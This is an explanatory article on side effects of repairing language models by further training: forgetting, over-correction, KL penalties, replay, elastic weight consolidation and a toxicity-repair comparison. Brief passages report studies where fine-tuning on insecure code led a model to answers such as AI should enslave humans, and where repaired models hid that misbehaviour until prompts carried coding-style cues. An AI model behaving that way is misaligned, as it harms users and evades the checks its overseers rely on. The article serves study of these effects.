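# Side Effects of Repairing Language Model Behaviour by Continued Training

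## Repairing a language model by further training on better answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and the finished model usually has some unwanted behaviours, such as insulting people, repeating common falsehoods, or agreeing with whatever the user said last. A common remedy is to collect examples of the answers the model should have given and train it further on them, to make those answers more probable. Repair here means changing a finished model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to remove an unwanted behaviour.

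The weights that produce a model's bad answers also produce the rest of its behaviour. Further training on good answers alone may therefore reduce the model's general ability, overcorrect the original fault, or change behaviour that nobody meant to change. To limit these side effects, researchers have proposed penalising the model for moving away from its old outputs, mixing ordinary text into the training data, training on answers the model itself wrote, or changing only some of its layers.

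### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Training uses existing text. At each position, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the negative log-likelihood loss. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient descent) and moves on to the next batch of text.

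Suppose the desired answer to some prompt is "That is wrong", with one token per word, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. After some training, the token probabilities might be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The total loss is then 1.02, and the probability of the whole answer has risen to 0.36.

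Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and higher is worse. In the example it falls from about 2.15 to about 1.41. A perplexity of 2.15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is higher on real text. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.44 for an unrepaired GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, on a test set of Wikipedia articles.

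Researchers often check whether a repair has damaged a model by comparing its perplexity on ordinary text before and after. The comparison takes little compute but covers little of the model's behaviour. Very few tokens in an encyclopedia article depend on whether the model gives way to a user's objection or refuses a reasonable request, so either behaviour can change a great deal while perplexity hardly changes.

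### The repair problem

Imtiaz and colleagues formalise the problem using three kinds of data: prompts that provoke the fault, with the bad answers to them; desired answers to the same prompts; and ordinary text, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The goal is to stop the model from giving similar bad answers to similar prompts while disturbing its other behaviour as little as possible.

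In their experiments, the fault was toxic language. They used 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations that GPT-2 models had generated from Wikipedia prompts. For ordinary text, they had each model generate about 15,000 passages without a prompt, assuming these would resemble its original training data, and removed the roughly 1.2 per cent that an automatic scorer rated as toxic.

This formulation omits prompts that resemble the provoking ones but for which the old response was right. Suppose a model backs down whenever a user objects. The provoking prompts are those in which the user is mistaken, and in the desired answers the model stands firm. When the user's objection is correct, the prompt looks almost the same, but the model should back down. Passages written from an empty start will contain few such exchanges, if any, so a model that never backs down could fully satisfy the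 formal problem.

### Two forms of plain continued training

Plain continued training is further training that only makes desirable text more likely, without penalizing changes to the model, mixing in ordinary text or freezing any weights. It takes two forms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of prompts and desired answers. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for the answer, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

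maximise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is the loss from the example above with the sign reversed, summed over all the pairs. In this objective the prompt serves only as context, and the loss comes from the tokens of the answer.

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) needs no prompts. It continues the original next-token training on documents of a chosen kind, such as non-toxic web pages, with a loss on every token. The training data may therefore contain no prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour. The hope is that a general shift towards decent text will carry over to the model's responses to such prompts. SFT targets those responses more directly, but a person or another model must supply the answers.

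Neither objective contains a term for text outside the training set, so any weight change that makes the desired text more probable counts as an improvement, regardless of its effect on other text.

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) devised DAPT, in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, to fit a model to a subject rather than to repair it. They took RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words in a passage rather than the next token, and continued its training on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews before fine-tuning it to classify texts. On a test of why one research paper cites another, the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4. Extra training on an irrelevant subject usually left the model worse than no extra training. After training on computer science papers, the score for spotting partisan news fell from 86.6 to 76.4, although that test had only 65 articles and the scores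 varied a good deal between runs. Engineers still use DAPT to teach a model a subject. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes it as continued next-token training on a smaller, focused set of data.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) applied continued training to misbehaviour rather than subject matter. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and found that five language models could produce abusive text even from innocuous ones. Continued training of GPT-2 on non-toxic documents was among the most effective remedies they tried, but it only reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at an innocuous opening from 48 to 23 per cent. They checked the repaired model's perplexity to see whether it was still a reasonable language model.

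The training documents were filtered for toxicity using an automatic scorer, and Gehman and colleagues warn that such scorers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities, such as "I'm a gay man". The filtered collection will probably lack some harmless writing about those groups, and a model trained on it could learn to avoid the subject as well as the abuse.

### KL divergence and why its order matters

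To limit how far a repair moves the model, one needs a measure of distance from the starting point. The starting point is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the repair. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. Since P supplies the weights in the average, swapping P and Q changes the result. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the new model gives 0.5 and 0.5. Then

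KL(new‖reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(reference‖new) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The gap widens when the old model almost never gave one of the answers. With reference probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and the same new probabilities, KL(new‖reference) is about 2.76 and KL(reference‖new) only about 0.69. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training models after their first stage, explains that KL(new‖reference) is large when the new model often produces outputs the old one hardly ever produced, while KL(reference‖new) is large when the new model has stopped producing outputs that were common before.

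A KL penalty adds one of these quantities to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient that sets its strength. Researchers must choose which prompts to compare the two models on, as well as the order of the models in the divergence. Imtiaz and colleagues penalise KL(new‖reference) on ordinary text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) penalises the same quantity on the new task's prompts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also uses the new task's prompts, but it measures KL(reference‖new) to predict damage rather than as a penalty. Because of these differences, divergence values from the three works can't be compared directly.

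Lambert shows that the SFT loss equals KL(desired‖model) plus a constant, where "desired" is the distribution the training answers come from. Minimising the loss pulls the model towards those answers, and the formula does not include the reference model.

Replay limits how much repair changes the model by mixing ordinary or earlier training text into the repair set. Makers of openly available models seldom publish their training data, so Riemer and colleagues use a public collection of web text as a substitute.

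### Variants of the training, and a related failure

Many repairs do not retrain all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. This greatly reduces the number of trained parameters, but Riemer and colleagues point out that the product can still alter every entry of the original matrix, so training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

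Training answers can come from people, another model, or the model being trained. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, normally uses on-policy data.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred answer. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, measuring both against a reference model. Plain continued training uses neither the dispreferred answers nor the reference model.

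Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of selected questions, up from none before the training. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans.

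### Four kinds of side effect

Forgetting is a decline in abilities the model had before the repair. For example, an assistant that a shop has trained to stop swearing at customers might start making mistakes in Portuguese. Tests of general ability run before and after the repair will catch this if they cover Portuguese.

An over-corrected model avoids the bad behaviour but also withholds similar behaviour that was right. For example, a model that used to give way to every objection now stands firm even when a user correctly tells it that the meeting is on Tuesday. To detect over-correction, a tester needs pairs of prompts that look alike but call for opposite responses.

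An off-target change is a shift in some behaviour that the repair data did not address. For example, a model trained to be less rude might start giving much shorter recipes. It can still write long ones, and some cooks may prefer the short ones, but nobody chose the change. Almost any further training shifts some behaviour, so comparing the repaired model with the original is not enough to show that the repair data caused a particular change. A good study also trains a control model in the same way on other data. Betley and colleagues, who found misbehaviour after training on insecure code, trained a control on secure code and did not find the same misbehaviour, which ties the effect to the insecure solutions rather than to training on code in general.

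A repair can also hide a fault without removing it. For example, a chatbot trained to stop inventing refund rules might stop in ordinary conversation but invent them again when a customer asks for the rules as a table. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models with emergent misalignment from training on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt carried cues from the coding data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. A test that uses only ordinary prompts can miss both this kind of hidden fault and over-correction.

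### What studies of new skills can tell about repair

Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from experiments that teach a model something new, rather than repair its behaviour, and measure what it loses. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They defined forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Riemer and colleagues used five tasks, including simplifying text and writing headlines.

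These results are relevant to repair because SFT applies the same loss to a headline as to a polite reply. If training on headlines can wipe out general knowledge, there is no obvious reason why training on polite replies could not. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets among the tasks they did not train on, because fine-tuning often erodes safe behaviour.

The size of an effect seen when a model learns a new skill may not carry over to repairing its behaviour. A model that is rude in a third of its replies can already be polite, so repairing it may take a smaller change than teaching it a new skill. Success is also harder to define than in arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong, because a reply can be a little too agreeable.

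The largest difference between repairing a model and teaching it a new skill is in what should be preserved. An experimenter teaching a new skill wants to keep all the old ones, so a penalty that holds the model near its former outputs does no harm as long as the model still learns the new one. In a repair, some of those former outputs are the fault. A penalty on the prompts that provoke the fault pulls the model back towards it, and a penalty on ordinary text alone leaves similar prompts, where over-correction occurs, largely unprotected.

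## Mathematical analysis: how training on new answers alone disturbs old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out how training on new answers alone affects old behaviour, using a model small enough to solve exactly. The model has no prompts and only two clusters of possible answers, called modes, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. Chen and colleagues had earlier simulated the same set-up.

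### The two-mode model

Let p_old be the distribution of old answers and p_new the distribution of new ones. The model's output is a mixture of the two,

q(y) = β p_old(y) + (1 − β) p_new(y),

where β is the share of old behaviour. Both modes are already exactly right, and training can change only β. A learner could hardly have a better start, since it has nothing left to learn except how often to use each mode.

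Training on new answers alone minimises KL(p_new‖q). Suppose the modes don't overlap, so that no answer belongs to both. For any new answer, the old mode then contributes nothing to q(y), which equals (1 − β) p_new(y). The ratio inside the logarithm is 1/(1 − β) for every new answer, and therefore

KL(p_new‖q) = log 1/(1 − β).

If the model's version of the new mode is imperfect, the formula gains a second term that doesn't depend on β. The table below shows the loss for four values of β, first with training on new answers alone (middle column) and then with a tenth of the training answers coming from the old mode (right-hand column).

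| Old share β | Loss, new answers only | Loss, one tenth old answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |

When a model is trained only on new answers, the loss keeps falling as β drops to 0. The model with the lowest loss therefore never gives an old answer, even though it had the old answers exactly right. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that β = 0 is also the only optimum when the modes overlap, as long as the two distributions differ.

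However, training approaches this optimum slowly. If training adjusts the log-odds of the old share β, then without overlap the log-odds fall at a rate equal to β, so they fall more slowly as β shrinks. β takes about 3 units of training time to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, about 10 to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and about 92 to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. A short run can therefore leave much of the old behaviour in place.

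Some of this loss is intended in a repair. For the assistant that backs down whenever a user objects, let β be the share of objections to which it yields. Training only on examples of standing firm pushes β towards 0. If users are right in 30 per cent of cases, an assistant with β = 0 responds wrongly in all of those cases.

Replay changes the optimum. If a share λ of the training answers comes from the old mode, the loss without overlap becomes

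λ log(λ/β) + (1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/(1 − β)),

which is zero at β = λ and positive everywhere else. The old answers have to be in the training data for this to work. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also consider blending a fixed share of old behaviour into the model's output while still training on new answers alone. The trainable β then still goes to 0, and only the blended-in share survives.

The share of replayed yielding answers in the training data determines how often the assistant yields. If it yields in a tenth of the training answers, it will yield a tenth of the time after training, however often its users are right. Replaying ordinary text would not preserve this behaviour, because such exchanges are rare in it.

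### Why the reverse direction of KL keeps the old mode

Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(desired‖model). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be written as minimising the reverse, KL(model‖target), for a particular target. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, explored this reading of penalised reinforcement learning as an attempt to match a distribution. With reward r and penalty strength τ, the target is

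target(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

The reference model's probability is a factor in the target, so any answer the reference model gave keeps some probability as long as its reward is finite. Suppose the reference model gives old answers 90 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a new answer and 0 for an old one. At τ = 0.5, new answers have a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 against 0.9 for old ones, so old answers make up 55 per cent of the target. At τ = 0.1 they make up only 0.04 per cent, so they remain possible but would almost never appear in practice.

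If the target has an old share of α, the model has an old share of β, and the old and new answers do not overlap, the reverse divergence is β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α)). Both this and the forward divergence to the same target are smallest at β = α. The old mode therefore survives because the target includes it, and the order of the two distributions has little to do with it. Reverse KL towards new answers alone would not help, since without overlap it is infinite for any β above 0. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, likewise observe that the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives.

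The reverse direction does offer some protection against a second kind of damage, in which the old mode keeps its share but its content drifts. For two bell curves of equal width with centres δ standard deviations apart, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the pull on an already correct old mode shrinks at least as fast as exp(−δ²/8), apart from factors that grow much more slowly. That expression is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8. The guarantee is weakest for old behaviour that closely resembles the new, where over-correction happens.

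All this assumes a model that can move one mode without moving the other. Chen and colleagues also simulated a model consisting of a single bell curve, which had to leave the old mode to reach the new one. They trained it until its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9. By then, the forward direction had reduced its overlap with the old mode by 0.64 and the reverse direction by 0.70, so the forward direction did better, contrary to the usual ranking. With two separately movable curves, the model lost 0.12 in the forward direction and almost nothing in the reverse direction. Chen and colleagues think the two-curve case is closer to a real language model, which is a plausible assumption.

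Reverse-KL training also has a practical problem because it samples from the model itself. A model with β = 0.01 has a 53 per cent chance of producing no old answers in a batch of 64, and such a batch acts like training on new answers alone. If a tenth of the samples come from stored old answers, the chance drops to 0.06 per cent, and reweighting the samples keeps the objective unchanged.

### Harm through shared weights

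The main limitation of the two-mode model is that it doesn't include prompts. A real model can stand firm in reply to one prompt and yield in reply to another. If every prompt had its own weights, training on the provoking prompts would remove the old answers there and leave all other replies unchanged. Damage to replies to other prompts therefore also requires weights that the prompts share.

A first-order calculation shows how. Write g_repair for the gradient of the repair loss, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and g_other for the gradient of the loss on some other task. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by −η g_repair. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

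change in the other task's loss ≈ −η g_repair · g_other.

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the repair also helps the other task, and if it is negative, the repair harms it.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_repair = (2, 1), g_other = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1. The dot product of the two gradients is −2 + 1 = −1, so the other task's loss rises by about 0.1. The table also shows the effect of freezing one of the weights.

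| Weights trained | Change in repair loss | Change in the other task's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Second only (first frozen) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| First only (second frozen) | −0.4 | +0.2 |

Freezing the first weight turns the harm into a benefit, which is the argument for choosing where to update. Freezing the second doubles the harm, because its update was partly offsetting the damage. However, freezing the first weight also gives up four fifths of the progress on the repair. A third task with the gradient (1, −1) would gain 0.1 from training both weights but lose 0.1 if the first were frozen, so no choice of layer is safe for every task.

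A real case was kinder than this example. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion weights while training them on new text. Most of the forgetting was in the output embeddings of tokens that the new text rarely contained, while the new learning took place elsewhere. (A token's output embedding is the row of weights that produces its score as a candidate for the next token.)

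The formula for the loss suggests why training on new answers alone disturbs old behaviour. When a token is not the next one in the text, the slope of the loss with respect to its score equals its current probability, which is always positive, so the training step lowers the score. Training never pushes up the score of a token that doesn't appear in the new text.

Han and colleagues then changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, to protect against this. The change removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably, without slowing the new learning. Editing the affected rows afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent. Their method is for new text that leaves much of the vocabulary unused. Polite replies in the model's usual language may leave less of it unused than a corpus in a new language would, but a few thousand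 short replies will still miss many words.

### From divergence to test scores

The dot product has to be worked out separately for every task one cares about. KL divergence offers a more general guarantee. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, consider any test that scores answers between 0 and 1, and prove that

|change in average score| ≤ average over test prompts of √(2 KL(new‖reference)).

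The change in expected score on a prompt is limited by how much probability moves from some answers to others. This amount is the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Khan and colleagues allow for twice the distance, but a single distance is enough for scores between 0 and 1, because the scores of any two answers differ by at most 1. The bound then tightens to the average of √(KL/2).

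If the divergence is 0.02 on every test prompt, the tighter bound is √0.01 = 0.1. A model that scored 0.70 before the repair will score between 0.60 and 0.80 after it. The looser bound allows a change of 0.2.

The bound quickly becomes useless as answers get longer, because the divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, and √(2/2) = 1, so the bound allows any change. A small mean divergence can also come from a large change on a few prompts. For example, a mean of 0.02 could come from a divergence of 2 on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. The average score could then move by at most 0.01, but the model might fail every affected prompt, which might be all the prompts in Portuguese.

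The theorem concerns the test prompts, but in their experiments Khan and colleagues measured divergence on the new task's prompts, as Shenfeld and colleagues did. A small divergence there guarantees nothing about other prompts. It may still predict forgetting in practice, but only experiments can show that. A large divergence doesn't prove harm either, since a model that has merely switched from "Yes" to "Correct" would also show one.

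### The Fisher approximation and elastic weight consolidation

A KL penalty requires the reference model's probabilities during training. For small changes, one can estimate the divergence from the weights alone. If Δ is the list of changes to the weights, then

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entries are averages of products of slopes: for each pair of weights, take the slopes of log P(answer) with respect to the two, multiply them, and average over prompts and over answers drawn from the model. A large diagonal entry means that the model's outputs are sensitive to that weight.

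The factor ½ comes from the Taylor expansion. At Δ = 0 the two models are identical, so the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, so its slope is also zero. The first remaining term is half the second derivative times the square of the change, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the second derivative at that point is the Fisher matrix. Riemer and colleagues omit the ½ from the approximation but include it in their next formula.

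A model with one weight shows that the formula needs the ½. Let the probability of "yes" be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starting from θ = 0, where it is 0.5 and F = 0.25. Raising θ by 0.4 moves the probability to 0.599, and the exact divergence is 0.0196. The formula gives 0.0200 with the ½ and 0.0400 without it. The approximation is accurate only for small changes in θ. Raising θ from 0 to 4 gives an exact divergence of 0.60, while the formula with the ½ gives 2.

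Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built a penalty on this idea and called it elastic weight consolidation. It works like a set of springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to the old task. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the loss in full. With θᵢ* for the old value of weight i and c for the strength of the penalty, it is

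L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The factor of ½ makes little difference to training here, because tuning c compensates for it. However, leaving it out doubles the estimate when the penalty is compared with a measured divergence.

The sum uses only the diagonal of F because a full matrix for a billion weights would have a billion billion entries. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the diagonal value Fᵢ as the average squared slope over the data. This average equals the true Fisher value only if the model's predictions match those data.

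Dropping the off-diagonal entries can make the estimated effect of a weight change badly wrong. Suppose the output depends mostly on the difference between two weights, with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of −0.9. Raising both weights by 1 barely alters the output, and the full formula gives 0.1, while the diagonal version gives 1. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the full formula gives 1.9 and the diagonal version still gives 1.

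Elastic weight consolidation in effect freezes weights by degrees, so it has the same difficulty as the two-weight example. The Fisher values don't measure whether the old outputs were worth keeping. If they are computed on prompts that provoke the fault, the penalty will preserve the fault, as a KL penalty on those prompts would.

### Correct answers in an unfamiliar style

Repair data often come from a person or a stronger model, whose phrasing differs from that of the model being repaired. In a model simple enough to analyse completely, Liang and colleagues prove that this difference can do harm even when the answers are right.

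In the analysis, a prompt is a list of numbers. Each prompt has two possible meanings, one of which is correct, and each meaning has several wordings. The same rule decides the correct meaning in every task. The model computes a score for each wording as a weighted sum of the prompt's numbers and outputs the wording with the highest score. The teacher always gives the correct meaning but may favour some wordings over others.

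Liang and colleagues split each wording's weights into a part common to its meaning and a part peculiar to the wording. They then compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards the right meaning in any wording. On the common part, the two methods push in the same direction from the same starting point. On the wording part they differ. Reinforcement learning leaves it at zero if it starts at zero. Under fine-tuning, the average first step moves the weights of a wording along the task's average prompt μ by

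(η/2) (ρ − 1/M) μ,

where M is the number of wordings per meaning and ρ is the share of the time the teacher uses this one. (There is a second component, along the direction that decides the correct meaning, which can't by itself produce errors so long as the model's grasp of the meaning is firm enough.)

Suppose "Yes" and "Correct" share one meaning, and "No" and "Incorrect" share the opposite meaning. A teacher always says "Correct" for the first meaning and uses "No" and "Incorrect" equally often for the second. Then ρ is 1 for "Correct", 0 for "Yes", and ½ for both "No" and "Incorrect". "Correct" moves by +(η/4)μ, "Yes" moves by −(η/4)μ, and the other two words don't move.

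Suppose that, after some training, the common part favours the negative meaning by only 0.2 on a prompt whose right answer is negative. If the prompt resembles the average training prompt enough to raise the score of "Correct" by 0.3, then "Correct" beats both negative words by 0.1. The model's increased preference for one word now makes it give the wrong meaning, although every example it trained on was right.

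The theorem covers a model that starts with no errors on the old task and no preference among wordings. If the new task's average prompt isn't zero and the teacher's strongest preference differs in strength between the two meanings, fine-tuning causes errors on both the old and the new task over a finite stretch of training, while reinforcement learning causes none. The guaranteed error is larger when the old task's prompts lie further in the direction of the new task's average prompt and the model's original grasp of the meaning was weaker.

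Liang and colleagues also simulated eight tasks in sequence with six wordings per meaning. When they averaged out the sampling noise, fine-tuning caused forgetting at every learning rate they tried, but reinforcement learning did not. The gap disappeared when the teachers had no favourite wordings or when the average prompts were zero, which links the effect to the proposed cause.

The result applies to a greatly simplified model, which is linear, outputs single tokens, and represents each prompt with fixed numbers. Fine-tuning a language model also changes its internal representation of prompts. The harm in this simplified model is temporary, since the errors on both tasks fade to zero with small enough steps and long enough training.

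### What the proofs establish about large models

A proof about a small model can show that one condition is enough to cause forgetting, or that another isn't needed. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's model forgets despite having ample capacity for both modes, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. Bad data can't be the whole explanation either, because forgetting also occurs in Liang and colleagues' model, where the teacher makes no mistakes. Neither result establishes how large the effect is in a model with billions of weights.

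The two analyses have conflicting implications for how long to train on new answers. In the two-mode model, longer training always removes more of the old behaviour, whereas in the linear model, enough further training undoes the damage. A developer will therefore have to measure the effect on old behaviour to decide when to stop.

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried to predict forgetting from measurements of real models at the start of training. They used LoRA on models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They picked facts the model already knew and tracked the margin of each, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. By nudging the weights slightly, they built a first-order model of how the margins respond. It predicted the effects of other small nudges almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.974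 and 0.998, but all five predictions of forgetting that they based on it and registered in advance failed.

The predictions failed because the weights moved too far for the approximation to hold. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which Su and Zhang had checked the approximation. More careful local measurement would not have made the predictions reliable in general. Su and Zhang prove that two systems can match near the starting point in their values, their noise and any number of derivatives, and still differ by any amount in the probability of an event two steps later. The approximation also depended on plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's step, the margins stopped responding in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps.

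For some facts, Su and Zhang could use the same measurements to get a weaker but still useful result, a bound on the chance that the margin would approach zero during a run. The most careful version of their method certified 24 per cent of the eligible facts in this way across 112 conditions, and the models forgot none of the certified facts in 34,256 pairings of a certified fact with a test run. The models also retained most of the facts that the method could not certify. Each certificate applies to one fact, one starting point and a run of 40 or 80 steps, and the measurements for a 40-step run typically took as much computation as 38 such runs.

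## A direct comparison of repair methods on toxic language models

Imtiaz and colleagues measured the side effects of repairing toxic language in real models. They used the same pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations to repair three models with five methods: DAPT, DAPT with a KL penalty, DPO, and their own method, IRepair, with and without the penalty. At each step, IRepair chooses one part of the model and trains only that part.

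The models were GPT-2 with 812 million weights, GPT-2 with 1.61 billion and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. All three only continue text because they were not trained to follow instructions. The DAPT in this study is close to supervised fine-tuning because the models trained on non-toxic continuations of prompts that also had toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues had instead used filtered web pages.

To measure toxicity, Imtiaz and colleagues had each model continue 1,199 prompts that had drawn toxic text from every model Gehman and colleagues tested. An automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rated the continuations, and the average rating is on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured general ability by perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels, each with a last word that is hard to guess without reading the whole passage.

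### How IRepair chooses what to train

All three models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The models have between 24 and 48 blocks. IRepair repeats these steps:

1. Take a small batch of non-toxic continuations and the toxic continuations paired with them.
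2. Compute the loss on the toxic continuations and its gradient.
3. For each block, square the slopes of all its weights, add them up and take the square root. The result is the norm of the block's gradient, which Imtiaz and colleagues call its sensitivity.
4. Select the block with the largest norm and freeze the rest of the model.
5. Train the selected block for one step on the non-toxic continuations.

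Suppose one block has two weights with slopes of 3 and 4, and another has two with slopes of 1 and 2. The norms are 5 and about 2.2, so IRepair trains the first block. That step changes the slopes, and the next batch contains different text, so the second block may then have the larger norm. Imtiaz and colleagues wanted this flexibility because they expected several blocks to contribute to toxic output and the worst block to change as training corrected it.

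Earlier methods found the relevant part of a network by measuring how strongly its units responded to the input. Imtiaz and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for attention, where the model multiplies pairs of numbers to decide which earlier tokens matter. In their example, −3 times −5 gives 15, the highest score in its row, but a method that treats negative values as inactive would have discarded both numbers.

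The gradient norm measures how strongly a block's weights affect the probability of toxic text, but the same weights may affect the probability of all other text just as strongly. To first order, the harm to another task depends on the dot product of the repair gradient with that task's gradient. IRepair chooses a block without using this dot product or any comparison with ordinary text, so its choice doesn't guarantee that other tasks will be unharmed.

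IRepair also never trains the token embeddings or the final output layer, because it ranks only the blocks. Han and colleagues found that most forgetting occurred in the output embeddings. Some of IRepair's advantage over DAPT could therefore come from not training the embeddings, regardless of which block it trains.

### The penalty and its ordinary text

With the penalty, the loss is

α · NLL + KL(new‖reference),

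where NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the non-toxic continuations, α sets the strength of the repair, and the KL term compares the two models on ordinary text. Imtiaz and colleagues set α to 0.5 for both methods that use the penalty.

Each model wrote its own ordinary text without a prompt, starting from only the marker that opens a document. At each position, the software chose from the most likely tokens that together held 90 per cent of the probability. Imtiaz and colleagues removed every passage with a toxicity score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

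This recipe needs no outside data, and it covers whatever the model tends to write unprompted. It probably covers rare words less well, because the sampling rule excludes the least likely tokens at every position. The penalty also has no effect at the first step, because the two models are still identical.

### Results on the three models

The table gives toxicity and WikiText-2 perplexity for each model. Lower is better for both.

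| Method | GPT-2 812M: toxicity | Perplexity | GPT-2 1.61B: toxicity | Perplexity | GPT-Neo 1.3B: toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 41.5 | 19.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 40.9 | 14.6 |
| DAPT | 12.0 | 27.0 | 39.7 | 23.0 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| DAPT + KL | 13.9 | 23.0 | 5.2 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 16.2 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 24.1 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| IRepair | 7.7 | 20.9 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 5.7 | 16.6 |
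| IRepair + KL | 5.1 | 22.4 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 16.5 |

Averaged over the models, DAPT cut toxicity by 36 per cent and raised perplexity by 30 per cent. With the penalty, DAPT cut toxicity by 56 per cent and raised perplexity by 15 per cent. DPO cut toxicity by 62 per cent and raised perplexity by 20 per cent. IRepair cut toxicity by 82 per cent and raised perplexity by 8 per cent; with the penalty, these figures were 89 and 11 per cent. The methods rank the same by perplexity on LAMBADA, which rose by 33 per cent for DAPT and 8 per cent for IRepair with the penalty.

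LAMBADA is a better test than WikiText-2 of whether repair harms performance on unrelated text. The prompts in the repair data came from the WikiText-2 training set, so the WikiText-2 test articles resemble the text the models had just been trained on.

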